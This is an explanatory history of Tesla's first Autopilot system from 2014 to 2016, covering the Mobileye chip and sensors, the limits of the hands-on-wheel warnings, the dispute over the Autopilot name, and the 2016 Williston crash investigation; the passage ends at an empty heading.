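# The origins of Tesla Autopilot: the Mobileye partnership and the first hardware, 2014 to 2016

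## The first hardware and how it saw the road, 2013 to 2015

Autopilot is Tesla's brand name for its driver-assistance features, which take over part of the driving while a person stays responsible for the car. Tesla built the first version around a camera chip from the Israeli supplier Mobileye and put it in new cars from autumn 2014 until October 2016. In those years the name mainly meant the combination of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

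Engineers grade such systems on a scale from the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no driver needed anywhere). A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering, and a Level 2 system controls both. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applied the scale to Tesla in its *ODI Resume* (2017). It rated the cruise control alone as Level 1 and the cruise control with Autosteer on as Level 2. At both levels the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take control at once, even though at Level 2 there is much less for the hands and feet to do.

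Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, discussed an autopilot for Tesla's cars in May 2013, in an interview that Newsday carried. He preferred the word "autopilot" to "self-driving" because planes have autopilots and people think of them as a good thing. Google was then testing driverless cars with lidar, a laser scanner on the roof, and Musk thought the sensors cost too much. He wanted to use cameras, with software that could interpret the images. He wrote in an email that Tesla would "most likely" develop the system itself, though he left open a joint project with Google and added that Tesla was not yet focused on the system. Seventeen months later Tesla announced a camera-based system, but another company supplied the part that interpreted the images.

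### Mobileye before Tesla

Amnon Shashua, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, founded Mobileye in 1999 with Ziv Aviram, later its chief executive, and a third partner. The company designed the EyeQ family of chips and wrote their software, which picked out vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs in the picture from a single camera. It normally sold to carmakers through "Tier 1" suppliers, the large parts companies that deliver finished components to the assembly line.

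By 2014 Mobileye was growing fast, and Tesla was one of its many customers. In its *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2014), the draft prospectus for its share sale, the company expected its products to be in 160 car models from 18 manufacturers by the end of that year. Twenty manufacturers, including BMW, Ford, General Motors and Tesla, had chosen it for models due by 2016. Revenue had risen from $19.2 million in 2011 to $81.2 million in 2013. The shares began trading in New York in the summer of 2014. According to *Mobileye closes initial public offering* (2014), the company's August statement, the sale raised $1.023 billion before costs, but most of the shares came from existing holders and only about $194 million went to Mobileye.

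In the prospectus, Mobileye also said it expected the first cars capable of hands-free highway driving in 2016, from two carmakers it did not name in that passage. It expected hands-free driving on country roads and in city traffic to follow in 2018 at the earliest.

### The launch of October 2014

The Model S cost about $90,000 but lacked safety aids common in cars costing tens of thousands of dollars less. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model S gets AWD, Autopilot, and awesome acceleration* (2014) repeated this complaint while welcoming the new equipment.

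Musk presented that equipment on 9 October 2014 in Hawthorne, California, alongside an all-wheel-drive Model S. Cars leaving the factory already had the hardware for what he called "autopilot", according to a Reuters story published by Fortune, *Tesla introduces all-wheel drive electric Model S with autopilot features* (2014). He cautioned that this was not fully autonomous driving and would not let a driver fall asleep at the wheel. Gizmodo reported that he thought a true self-driving car was still five or six years off.

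Tesla's launch post, which InvestSMART reprinted, listed the sensors as standard on every new Model S but left the features that would use them to "future software releases". Those features included steering within a lane and changing lanes, according to the copy of the post at Electric Cars Report. Buyers in October 2014 therefore received sensors whose main use would come later, through software that Tesla could send over the air. Owners of slightly older cars would not get these features because Tesla could not retrofit the sensors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla 'D' means 691-HP dual-motor option, autopilot, and more driving range*. In June 2015 Musk was still testing the unreleased feature himself every week, Fortune (2015) reported. Autosteer reached customers that October.

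### The parts of Hardware 1

The equipment, now usually called Hardware 1, consisted of a forward camera at the top of the windscreen with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, a forward radar in the lower grille, 12 ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, and electrically assisted brakes.

The EyeQ3 was Mobileye's third-generation chip, and the Model S was the first car to have it. Pirzada's *The Tesla AutoPilot* dates that debut to November 2014. Electronics360 had reported from the prospectus that Mobileye expected to ship the chip in 2015, so Tesla seems to have got it early. It was a modest chip, measuring 42 square millimetres, made on a 40-nanometre process, running at 500 MHz and drawing about 2.5 watts. It had four general-purpose cores and four vector processors, which apply the same arithmetic to many pixels at once.

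Most of that arithmetic is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Each vector core had 64 units that did this. Four cores with 64 units each, at 500 million cycles a second and busy 80% of the time, give about 102 billion operations a second (Pirzada prints "million", but his own figures multiply to billions). He compares this with 143 billion operations a second at 10 watts for the Tegra X1, a chip from the graphics company Nvidia. Per watt, the EyeQ3 comes out nearly three times better. That ratio is rough because the Tegra figure is based on only 28% of the chip's units being busy, a rate measured on a different Nvidia product. Mobileye had deliberately designed for 2 to 3 watts since the first EyeQ in 2004, Shashua said in the company's announcement of the next chip, carried in Fierce Sensors' *Moving Closer to Automated Driving, Mobileye Unveils EyeQ4 System-on-Chip*.

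Bosch supplied the radar. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio wave and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency, whereas a camera has to infer both. Radar is much worse than a camera at identifying objects.

The ultrasonic sensors also work by echo, but they use sound and have a much shorter range, which Tesla gave as 16 feet (4.9 metres) all round the car. That is plenty for parking or noticing a car alongside, but very little for a lane change on a motorway. A car coming up from behind 10 metres a second faster than the Tesla covers 4.9 metres in about half a second, so the driver still had to look. The brakes mattered because software could operate them precisely without the driver pressing the pedal.

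Mobileye supplied the chip and the software that recognised things in the image. Tesla turned the results into driving, and promised in its launch post features built on "digital control of motors, brakes, and steering". It is harder to say exactly where Mobileye's code ended and Tesla's began, because by late 2015 Mobileye's software was also producing a proposed path for the car.

### Measuring distance with one camera

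A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, so a small car nearby and a large one far away can take up the same area of the image. People judge depth partly by comparing the views from their two eyes, and some carmakers used two cameras for the same reason, but Mobileye had committed to using one.

Its solution was to estimate distance using the geometry of a flat road. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) worked out how accurately one camera can measure distance and closing speed for adaptive cruise control, and they drove a test car with the system over thousands of highway miles. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007) started from the same geometry in a Mobileye patent application, *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*. Neither document describes the EyeQ3's code, which came years later, but the geometry holds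 for any single camera looking down a flat road.

Suppose the camera sits at height *H* above the road and points at the horizon. Somewhere ahead, at distance *Z*, the back of another car meets the road surface. That point is *H* metres lower than the camera, and in the image it appears *y* pixels below the horizon. The triangle outside the camera and the smaller one inside it have the same shape, so *y* / *f* = *H* / *Z*, where *f* is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. Rearranged:

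*Z* = *f* × *H* / *y*

The table uses a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera height of 1.3 metres, which are round numbers for the arithmetic, not Tesla's specification. It gives the distance to the car for three positions in the image, and the distance the software would calculate if it placed the bottom of the car one pixel too high.

| Pixels below the horizon | True distance | Estimate with a one-pixel error |
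| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 25 m | 25.5 m |
| 26 | 50 m | 52 m |
| 13 | 100 m | 108 m |

When the distance doubles, the error roughly quadruples in metres and doubles as a percentage. *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025) gives errors for the 2003 method that fit this pattern, about 5% at 44 metres and 10% at 90 metres.

An error of one pixel is easy to make. The patent application lists three main causes of error: the software misplaces the point where the car ahead touches the road, it misplaces the horizon, or the road is not flat. With the lens in the example, one pixel corresponds to about 0.06 degrees. If a bump tips the nose of the car by a tenth of a degree and the software does not detect the change, its estimate of the distance to a car 100 metres away is off by more than 10 metres.

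Lane markings help here because lines that run parallel on the road converge in the image, and the point where they would meet shows where the horizon is at that moment. *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* describes the same correction for roads that are not flat.

The patent application describes another remedy, which uses the width of the car ahead. That width stays the same, so the software can estimate it over many frames to smooth out errors, then compute the distance from how wide the car looks in the current frame. A car 1.8 metres wide would cover 36 pixels at 50 metres and 18 at 100. This measurement barely depends on the horizon, but the software first needs some road-based measurements to learn the width.

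### Free space and path prediction

A system that recognises only vehicles and lane lines misses kerbs and concrete barriers, and it has no lines to detect where they have worn off. On Mobileye's third-quarter 2015 earnings call, Aviram said the company had just launched its first deep-learning functions, on Tesla's Autopilot. Deep learning replaces hand-written rules with a network of many layers of simple calculations, trained on examples until it gives the right answers.

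Mobileye called one of the functions semantic free space. The software classifies each pixel as either road the car could drive on or something else, such as a kerb, a barrier or a moving object. Its advantage over ordinary object detection is that it can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Mobileye had already advertised detection of kerbs, barriers and debris in its 2014 prospectus, under the heading of autonomous driving.

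The second function, holistic path prediction, used the whole road scene to choose the car's path through the free space. On an empty three-lane motorway, every lane and the exit ramp are free, so the car needs more than free space to choose between them. In principle, path prediction also lets a car hold a sensible course where the lane markings are faint or missing.

It is unclear how much Autosteer depended on these networks. NHTSA describes steering based on the lane markings and the vehicle directly ahead, and does not mention free space or path prediction. Aviram told the analysts that deep learning was one more layer on top of code from the previous 16 years, and that a single forward-facing camera gave a very limited view of the road.

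### Why camera and radar had to agree

Automatic emergency braking brakes the car without the driver when the system predicts a collision. In Tesla's cars it worked whether or not Autopilot was on. The driver could turn it off, but it came back on the next time the car started. It came with a collision warning that the driver could set to early, medium, late or off. This setting did not affect when the car braked.

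The car braked by itself only if both the camera and the radar detected a threat. Combining sensors in this way is called sensor fusion. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms rare but missed dangers more likely, because either sensor can prevent braking by failing to recognise a real threat. False alarms matter because a car that brakes hard on an open motorway for a shadow or a metal sign may get hit from behind, and its owner will soon switch the feature off.

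To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless situations and detects 95 of every 100 real dangers. If their mistakes are independent, both raise a false alarm together in only one of every million harmless situations. But both detect only about 90 of every 100 dangers, so the miss rate nearly doubles, from 5% to almost 10%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, and the real figures would differ.

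According to NHTSA, Tesla had designed both sensors for rear-end collisions. The EyeQ3 classified vehicles with the help of a large collection of images of their rear ends, and NHTSA noted that an unusual shape could delay or prevent classification. The design did not cover vehicles seen from the side, which became important in the fatal crash of May 2016.

Traffic-Aware Cruise Control used the same camera and radar for the gentler task of following the vehicle ahead at a gap measured in time. A two-second gap, for example, would be 60 metres at 30 metres a second and 30 metres at 15 metres a second. The system slowed the car only within set limits. If the Tesla was closing on the vehicle ahead too fast for those limits, the car warned the driver to brake.

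### Separate data sets

Networks of this kind improve with more examples. Tesla collected data from its customers' cars to improve its software, a practice it called fleet learning. Aviram told analysts in 2015 that this was Tesla's own project. Mobileye answered Tesla's technical questions for the project but otherwise took no part.

Mobileye built its own database with all its carmaker customers while they tested its system on the road. Aviram considered it much the bigger of the two, with a wider range of roads and countries. He also said the recordings were useless to anyone else, because Mobileye's system had made them and only that system could use them.

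If he was right, Tesla could not have taken Mobileye's data to another supplier, so it had a strong reason to gather its own. It is less clear how much of its own data Tesla could still have used after switching. The camera in a Hardware 1 car fed Mobileye's chip, so at least some of what Tesla learned about the road in those years had probably passed through Mobileye's software.

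## The October 2015 release and how it was sold

### What Version 7.0 switched on

Musk presented Version 7.0 of Tesla's software at the company's Palo Alto headquarters on 14 October 2015, and owners in much of the United States could install it the next day. It added Autosteer to the cars' existing cruise control, so a Model S could steer itself along a motorway.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands' with autopilot software* describes three other functions in the release. When the driver used the turn signal, the car moved into the next lane by itself. It could also parallel park. When the car detected a space at low speed, a "P" appeared on the instrument panel, and once the driver had answered a prompt on the screen, the car controlled the steering and speed. A side-collision warning made slight steering corrections as well as alerting the driver to vehicles that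 came too close.

Autopilot cost a one-time fee of $2,500, according to *These are Tesla’s new autopilot features* (Fehrenbacher, 2015). Most Model S owners did not have to pay it, because they had already bought a "technology package" that covered the same features. Owners who had bought neither still got the redesigned display and some safety improvements. Musk said Tesla had shipped 60,000 cars with the necessary hardware. Early testers had driven with the new features for several weeks before the release. About 50 of Tesla's 14,000 employees worked only on Autopilot.

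The release abroad followed soon after, as Korosec reported in *Elon Musk* (2015). On 18 October Musk wrote on Twitter that the release in Europe and Asia was waiting on regulators and that he hoped for approval within a few weeks. Five days later he announced that Autopilot had been approved in every country except Japan, where it was still under review.

### Promises and cautions

In its launch post, which GPS World's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot* quotes at length, Tesla promised to relieve drivers of "the most tedious and potentially dangerous aspects of road travel". It compared Autopilot to the systems airline pilots use in clear conditions, and added in the next sentence that the driver was still responsible for the car and ultimately in control.

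The comparison with an aircraft's autopilot is fair in one respect, since pilots also have to supervise theirs. But pilots train for that job, and at cruising altitude they usually have far more time to handle a problem than a driver has on a busy road. A buyer who pictures an airliner flying itself across an ocean will also understand the word "Autopilot" differently than a pilot would.

At the launch, Musk called the features "a profound experience" and said that Tesla's cars could have full autonomy in maybe three years, Fehrenbacher reported. A year earlier he had thought a true self-driving car was five or six years off, so his forecast had moved from about 2020 to about 2018. But he also stressed that the software was in "beta", meaning it was still being tested, and asked drivers to exercise great caution.

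His advice on hands was less strict than Tesla's written rule. GPS World quotes him as advising drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "at this early stage", which suggests that the advice would lapse as the software improved. Tesla's owner's manual required hands on the wheel at all times.

The press repeated both messages, often putting the exciting one first, as in CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). The Christian Science Monitor called the combination "no-hands cruise control" and then explained that drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel.

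### The first weeks

Within days of the launch, owners were posting videos of near misses and other errors, according to GPS World. The videos are evidence that the system could fail on ordinary roads, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did, because few people post videos of uneventful drives.

Mobileye (2015) published its third-quarter results on 3 November, less than three weeks after the release. On the call with analysts, its chief executive, Ziv Aviram, described the product as the best lane-keeping assistance and said that Mobileye had not presented it as an autopilot. What he called an autopilot would arrive in 2016, with several cameras and other sensors covering the area all around the car. Mobileye had also given 2016 in its prospectus as the year for the first hands-free motorway driving.

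Aviram also told the analysts that some drivers were abusing the system. Mobileye had heard a lot of praise for it, but had also heard about people driving much faster than Tesla recommended, and he thought some of them might get into trouble.

Aviram had a reason to distance Mobileye from any accidents, since it sold to many other carmakers. But he spoke without hindsight, six months before the fatal crash and eight months before the two companies announced their split. He also spoke well of the launch, calling it an important step, and said Tesla was willing to push ahead faster and more aggressively than any other carmaker.

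### What the car enforced and what it left to the driver

Version 7.1 followed in January 2016. The best account of its limits is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB examined that version because the car in the fatal crash of May 2016 was running it. The report separates hard constraints, which the car imposed automatically, from soft constraints, which Tesla gave the driver as cautions on the instrument screen and in the owner's manual.

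One hard constraint was that the driver had to fasten the seat belt before Autopilot would start. Cruise control required a speed above 18 mph unless there was a vehicle in front. Autosteer worked only with cruise control already on, and only where the camera detected lane markings.

The car also limited its speed on some roads. Where it could not determine the speed limit, it held the cruising speed to 45 mph and displayed the message "Driving on a Restricted Road". The driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator, but the car slowed to 45 mph again when the driver released it. On a road without a central divider, Version 7.1 allowed up to 5 mph above the speed limit. On a divided highway, it allowed up to 90 mph whatever the limit was.

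The soft constraints were much stricter. In the manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Vehicles join and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so no traffic crosses it. Tesla also warned drivers not to use the cruise control on city streets, or anywhere with pedestrians, bicycles or constantly changing traffic.

Some American highways have junctions and private driveways, and a driver could read "highways and limited-access roads" as permission to use Autosteer on them. On the next page of the manual, Tesla described the right roads more narrowly, as freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. Drivers also had to remember the 16 warnings and four cautions in the ten pages on driver assistance.

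The car did not enforce the rule about roads. A driver could switch on Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings, including one with crossing traffic, which the system could not reliably detect. The car already used satellite positioning, commercial map data and the camera's reading of speed signs to identify the type of road and adjust its top speed accordingly. The NTSB concluded that a carmaker could have used the same information to switch such a system off outside the conditions it was designed for. No US safety standard required Tesla to do so, and American manufacturers decide for themselves when new technology of this kind is ready for sale.

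### How the hands-on warning worked

At Level 2, safety depends on the driver watching the road, but Hardware 1 had no camera pointing at the driver. Tesla instead used a sensor that measured torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register.

When the car was travelling above 45 mph and detected no torque, Version 7.1 went through these steps:

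1. After 1 to 5 minutes, the words "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared on the instrument panel. The wait was shorter on an open road and longer behind another vehicle.
2. If the driver still did not touch the wheel, the car sounded a chime.
3. A second, louder chime followed.
4. A final message told the driver to put their hands on the wheel to maintain the set speed.
5. If nothing happened, the car braked to a stop in its lane and turned on its hazard lights.

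The first wait matters most because the car gave no sign during it that anything was wrong. At 74 mph, a car travels 1.2 miles during the shortest wait of 1 minute, 3.7 miles (6 km) in 3 minutes, and 6.2 miles during the longest wait. For comparison, the NTSB cites a United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in Europe in early 2018, that would require a visual warning after 15 seconds (about a third of a mile at 74 mph) and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

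At 45 mph or less, Version 7.1 gave no hands-on warning unless the car took a bend sharply enough to exceed a set sideways acceleration. Relaxing the check at low speeds was odd, because those speeds are typical of city streets, where Tesla's manual ruled out using cruise control. On a fairly straight street at 35 mph, a driver could keep their hands off the wheel indefinitely without a warning.

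Any touch also restarted the sequence, as often as the driver liked. A driver who got the first message every 3 minutes and briefly touched the wheel each time could drive for an hour with 20 touches and never hear a chime. Tesla tightened these rules in Version 8.0, after the fatal crash.

A driver could hold the wheel constantly while looking at a phone. The NTSB called steering torque a poor substitute for measuring attention, since driving is mainly a visual task. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo, like Tesla, sold Level 2 cars that relied on steering torque. The main alternative was a camera aimed at the driver's face, which Cadillac put in its 2018 CT6 to track head position.

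### How owners used it

The best early evidence of how owners ordinarily used Autopilot comes from a survey that finished before the fatal crash became public. Dikmen and Burns, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, questioned 162 Tesla owners online in April and May 2016 for their paper *Autonomous Driving in the Real World*. They recruited owners through forums and social media, and 121 answered every question.

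Nine in ten of those 121 had used Autopilot. Among the users, 31% said they always used it and another 58% said they often did. About 62% had seen the car do something unexpected with Autopilot on, and the owners described 91 such events in total.

Roughly three-quarters of the events involved lane detection. Cars swerved, tried to follow an exit ramp, or started to cross a lane line for no apparent reason, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. About 16% involved speed, such as sudden braking, mostly in heavy traffic. Almost all the drivers took over by hand, and most switched Autopilot back on once the problem had passed.

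Most of these owners did not think the events were very risky. Dikmen and Burns suggested this was because the owners expected flaws in a new product and none of the reported events had ended badly. They also thought frequent small failures might be keeping drivers alert. If so, a more reliable system would be more dangerous in one respect, because its drivers would have less reason to watch. Their later paper, *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, adds some support. Drivers who had experienced unexpected behaviour trusted Autopilot less than the others did, but trust rose over time in both groups.

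The sample limits how far these results generalize, since 94% of participants were male and 94% rated their computer skills as above average or expert. They were enthusiasts describing their own driving, and nobody checked how often they held the wheel. Their reports of taking safety seriously are therefore weaker evidence than their reports that the car often surprised them, which they had little reason to invent.

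Tesla owners in the survey rated how often they consulted the owner's manual to learn about their car at an average of 2.24 on a five-point scale, just above "rarely". For the Autopilot update, 79% had read the release notes and 74% had used online forums. A soft constraint that appeared only in the manual would have reached many of them late or second-hand, if at all.

### The argument over the name

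Tesla defended the name Autopilot by arguing that its customers understood it. In November 2016 it commissioned puls Marktforschung to survey 675 German owners. In the resulting report, *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), 98% said they understood that the driver must keep control of the car at all times, and 7% said the name had led them to believe that the car was fully autonomous and needed no supervision.

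By then Tesla also required owners to accept an on-screen warning, before they first used Autopilot, that it was an assist feature and that they had to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla repeated the aircraft comparison in the warning, this time to stress that a driver, like a pilot, has to stay in control. Another reminder appeared each time the driver switched Autopilot on.

The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks. In its online questionnaire, puls Marktforschung quoted Tesla's warnings and then asked whether, "based on these communications", the owner understood the rule, which would be hard to answer no to. Tesla also ran the survey four months after news of the fatal crash, when owners had heard a great deal about the limits of Autopilot.

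The 7%, about 47 of the 675 owners, may be the more informative figure, because few people like to admit that a product name fooled them. At the same rate, about 4,200 of the 60,000 cars that Tesla had equipped by October 2015 would have belonged to someone with a dangerous misunderstanding. This is only an illustration, since German owners in late 2016 may differ from American owners a year earlier.

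Critics worried about what the word "Autopilot" suggests to people, including those who never read the notices. Two consumer groups argued that the name and the marketing dangerously misled drivers, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*. In a later survey, researchers asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, including Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. They found that a name can give drivers the wrong idea of how attentive they need to be, as FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) reported.

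The two sides were partly measuring different people. Tesla surveyed owners who had used the system and clicked through its warnings, and most of them probably did know the rule. Their answers do not show whether the name misleads someone choosing or borrowing a car. Even owners who know the rule may not follow it, especially after the car has steered well for months.

### California's case and the withdrawal of the name

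The dispute took a decade to reach a ruling. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", a more ambitious package that Tesla had sold since 2016. The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, while Reuters' *Tesla avoids suspension by California regulator after corrective marketing changes* (2026) dates the first of them to 2022.

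Tesla answered that the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and had implicitly approved it by doing nothing. It also claimed free-speech protection under the First Amendment. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) sets out both arguments. The first has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but the DMV's delay did not make the name any clearer to buyers.

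An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla that November, proposing to suspend its licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. On 16 December the DMV accepted the finding that both terms were misleading, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The case concerned marketing from May 2021 onwards, so the ruling did not cover how Tesla had sold Hardware 1.

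Tesla dropped Autopilot as a product within those 60 days. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla removed the package from new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026. New cars kept Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, but buyers who wanted the car to steer had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at $99 a month. A subscriber would have paid more than the original $2,500 by the 26th month, although the subscription covers more than Autosteer did. Existing owners kept what they had bought, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*.

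The DMV's deadline may explain the timing, but Tesla also had a commercial motive. Electrek read the change as an attempt to sell more subscriptions while demand and profits were under pressure. Tesla could have satisfied the DMV by renaming the feature and leaving it in the cars, so the ruling alone does not explain why Tesla removed Autosteer.

The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. But in a complaint dated four days earlier, Tesla had asked a state court to overturn the DMV's decision, arguing that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. VCPost's *Tesla Sues California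 DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026) reported that Tesla maintained it repeatedly tells buyers the cars are not autonomous, which is much the same ground as the German survey.

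## The fatal crash of May 2016 and what investigators found

### The last 41 minutes

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old technology company owner from Ohio, died on 7 May 2016 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, drove under the trailer of a truck near Williston, Florida. He had finished a job in Cedar Key and was heading for the next one in North Carolina.

Most of what investigators know about the trip comes from a memory card in the car. Only Tesla had software that could read it, so the NTSB had to rely on the company to retrieve and interpret the data. The card also held some camera images, but none of the crash.

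The trip lasted 41 minutes, 37 of them on Autopilot. While Autopilot was on, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest period without detection was nearly six minutes. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, followed six times by the first chime, but it never sounded the second, louder one. Brown may have been using the chime as his cue to touch the wheel.

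He drove the first part of the trip on State Road 24, which has two lanes and no central divider. He then joined US Highway 27A, which becomes a divided highway shortly after the junction. Both roads have intersections, so neither was the kind of limited-access road that Tesla described in its manual. At 4:34:21 pm he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. He did not touch the controls again in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, during which the car covered about 2.3 miles.

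An oncoming truck turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph without braking and passed underneath, tearing off the car's roof. The car continued for about 910 feet (277 metres), through two fences and into a utility pole. The airbags deployed only when it hit the pole, 8.4 seconds after the first impact, probably because passing under the trailer had hardly slowed the car.

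The truck driver should have given way, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for not doing so. The gap in the median was big enough for his truck to wait in. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine whether he was impaired.

Brown had time to react too. The NTSB calculated from the shape of the road that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least 7 seconds, or about 230 metres at his speed. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, reasonable assumptions for a dry road, can stop from 74 mph in about 130 metres.

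Investigators found no alcohol or drugs in Brown's blood and no evidence of fatigue. They found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. Nobody has established why he was not watching the road.

### Why the car did not brake

Emergency braking could activate only if both the camera and the radar detected a threat, and the car recorded no detection of the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

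NHTSA noted that the EyeQ3, which relied on images of vehicle rears, would not classify the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the road, so radar measures it closing at the car's own speed, as it would a bridge or a road sign. Software that ignores bridges to avoid false alarms may also ignore the truck.

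NHTSA asked a dozen other carmakers and several major suppliers, and none of them had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016 either. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle that crossed its path or turned in front of it. A research project that reported in 2011 had run into the same difficulty, because a crossing vehicle is in view so briefly that the system recognises it very late or not at all.

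This explanation is not quite complete, because a Tesla on cruise control could also brake for an object in its path that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, as long as both the camera and the radar detected it. A trailer across both lanes seems to be such an object. Cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, enough to stop from 74 mph in about 110 metres, so the car could have stopped if it had detected the trailer in time. The recorded data do not show whether the camera missed the trailer, the radar discounted it, or both.

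### Tesla's explanations and Mobileye's

Tesla gave its first explanation on 30 June 2016 in a post titled "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Musk also suggested in a tweet he later deleted that the radar might have tuned out the truck, as it was meant to do with overhead signs.

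Mobileye responded that its technology was not meant for this kind of crash. In a statement that Electrek published, its communications chief, Dan Galves, said current emergency braking was meant to avoid rear-end collisions. He added that, starting in 2018, Mobileye's systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path.

In late July, Tesla told US Senate commerce committee staff that it was still considering the camera and radar theories, according to an unnamed source cited in Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016). Tesla's only comment on the meeting was that it had not suggested that the cameras or the radar "caused" the accident. International Business Times reported that the company also told the committee that automatic braking was "separate and distinct" from Autopilot.

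Tesla's two theories are compatible, since a failure by either sensor was enough to prevent braking. But without an image of the crash, no outside investigator could check how the trailer appeared in the camera's view. The sun probably did not blind the camera, since it was high and behind the car and a witness reported no problem with glare. A white trailer could still have blended into a pale sky.

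Mobileye's explanation has better support, from both NHTSA's track tests and its survey of carmakers. Even against a dark sky, the side of a trailer would have been a poor match for images of vehicle rears. But Mobileye had an interest in this account, and it soon used the crash as a reason for leaving Tesla.

Tesla correctly distinguished automatic braking from Autopilot, but this does not clear Autopilot, whose cruise control also did not slow the car.

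### Version 8.0

Tesla changed the radar and the warnings in Version 8.0. Owners began receiving it on 21 September 2016, according to *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016).

Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), posted on 11 September, described a plan to let the car brake on radar alone, even if the camera detected nothing. Radar works through fog, rain and snow, but metal reflects it like a mirror, so a drinks can with its hollow end facing the car can look like a large obstacle. Using the same hardware, the new software processed six times as many radar objects as before and compared snapshots taken every tenth of a second to separate real objects from stray reflections.

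Overhead signs were harder to handle. When a sign stands on a rise, or a bridge crosses a dip, the car appears to be heading straight for it, and neither satellite positioning nor map data gives height accurately enough to show whether the car will pass underneath. By the time the slope of the road changes, it is too late to brake.

Tesla planned to solve this by using its customers' cars to learn where these objects were. At first the cars would only record where the radar detected a stationary object and compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past the object, Tesla would add it to a "whitelist" of places where cars should not brake. Once the data indicated that false alarms would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently on radar alone, building up to full force when the system calculated a roughly 99.99% chance of a collision. Tesla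 did not explain how a car would distinguish a whitelisted bridge from a truck stopped underneath it.

Musk predicted that the changes would dramatically reduce the number and severity of crashes (Fowler, 2016, *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*), and thought they would probably have prevented Brown's death (Fortune, 2017). That is plausible, since a trailer is a large metal object and would not have been on the whitelist. But a year after the update, the NTSB concluded that Level 2 systems could not reliably respond to crossing traffic.

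The new warnings were stricter at high speed. Above 45 mph on a divided or limited-access road, the first warning came after 2 minutes with no vehicle ahead and after 3 minutes behind another vehicle. In Version 7.1, it had come after 1 to 5 minutes. Between 8 and 45 mph, the first warning came after 10 minutes. A driver who needed three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car.

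The last rule would probably have made the most difference in Brown's case. He had seven warnings in 41 minutes, so he would have lost Autosteer well before the crash unless the penalty had changed his behaviour. The shorter interval might not have helped. NHTSA lists the cruise-control stalk among the inputs Tesla used to judge whether a driver was engaged. If using it to raise the speed restarted the timer, Brown would have hit the trailer about eight seconds before a two-minute limit expired.

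### Two federal inquiries

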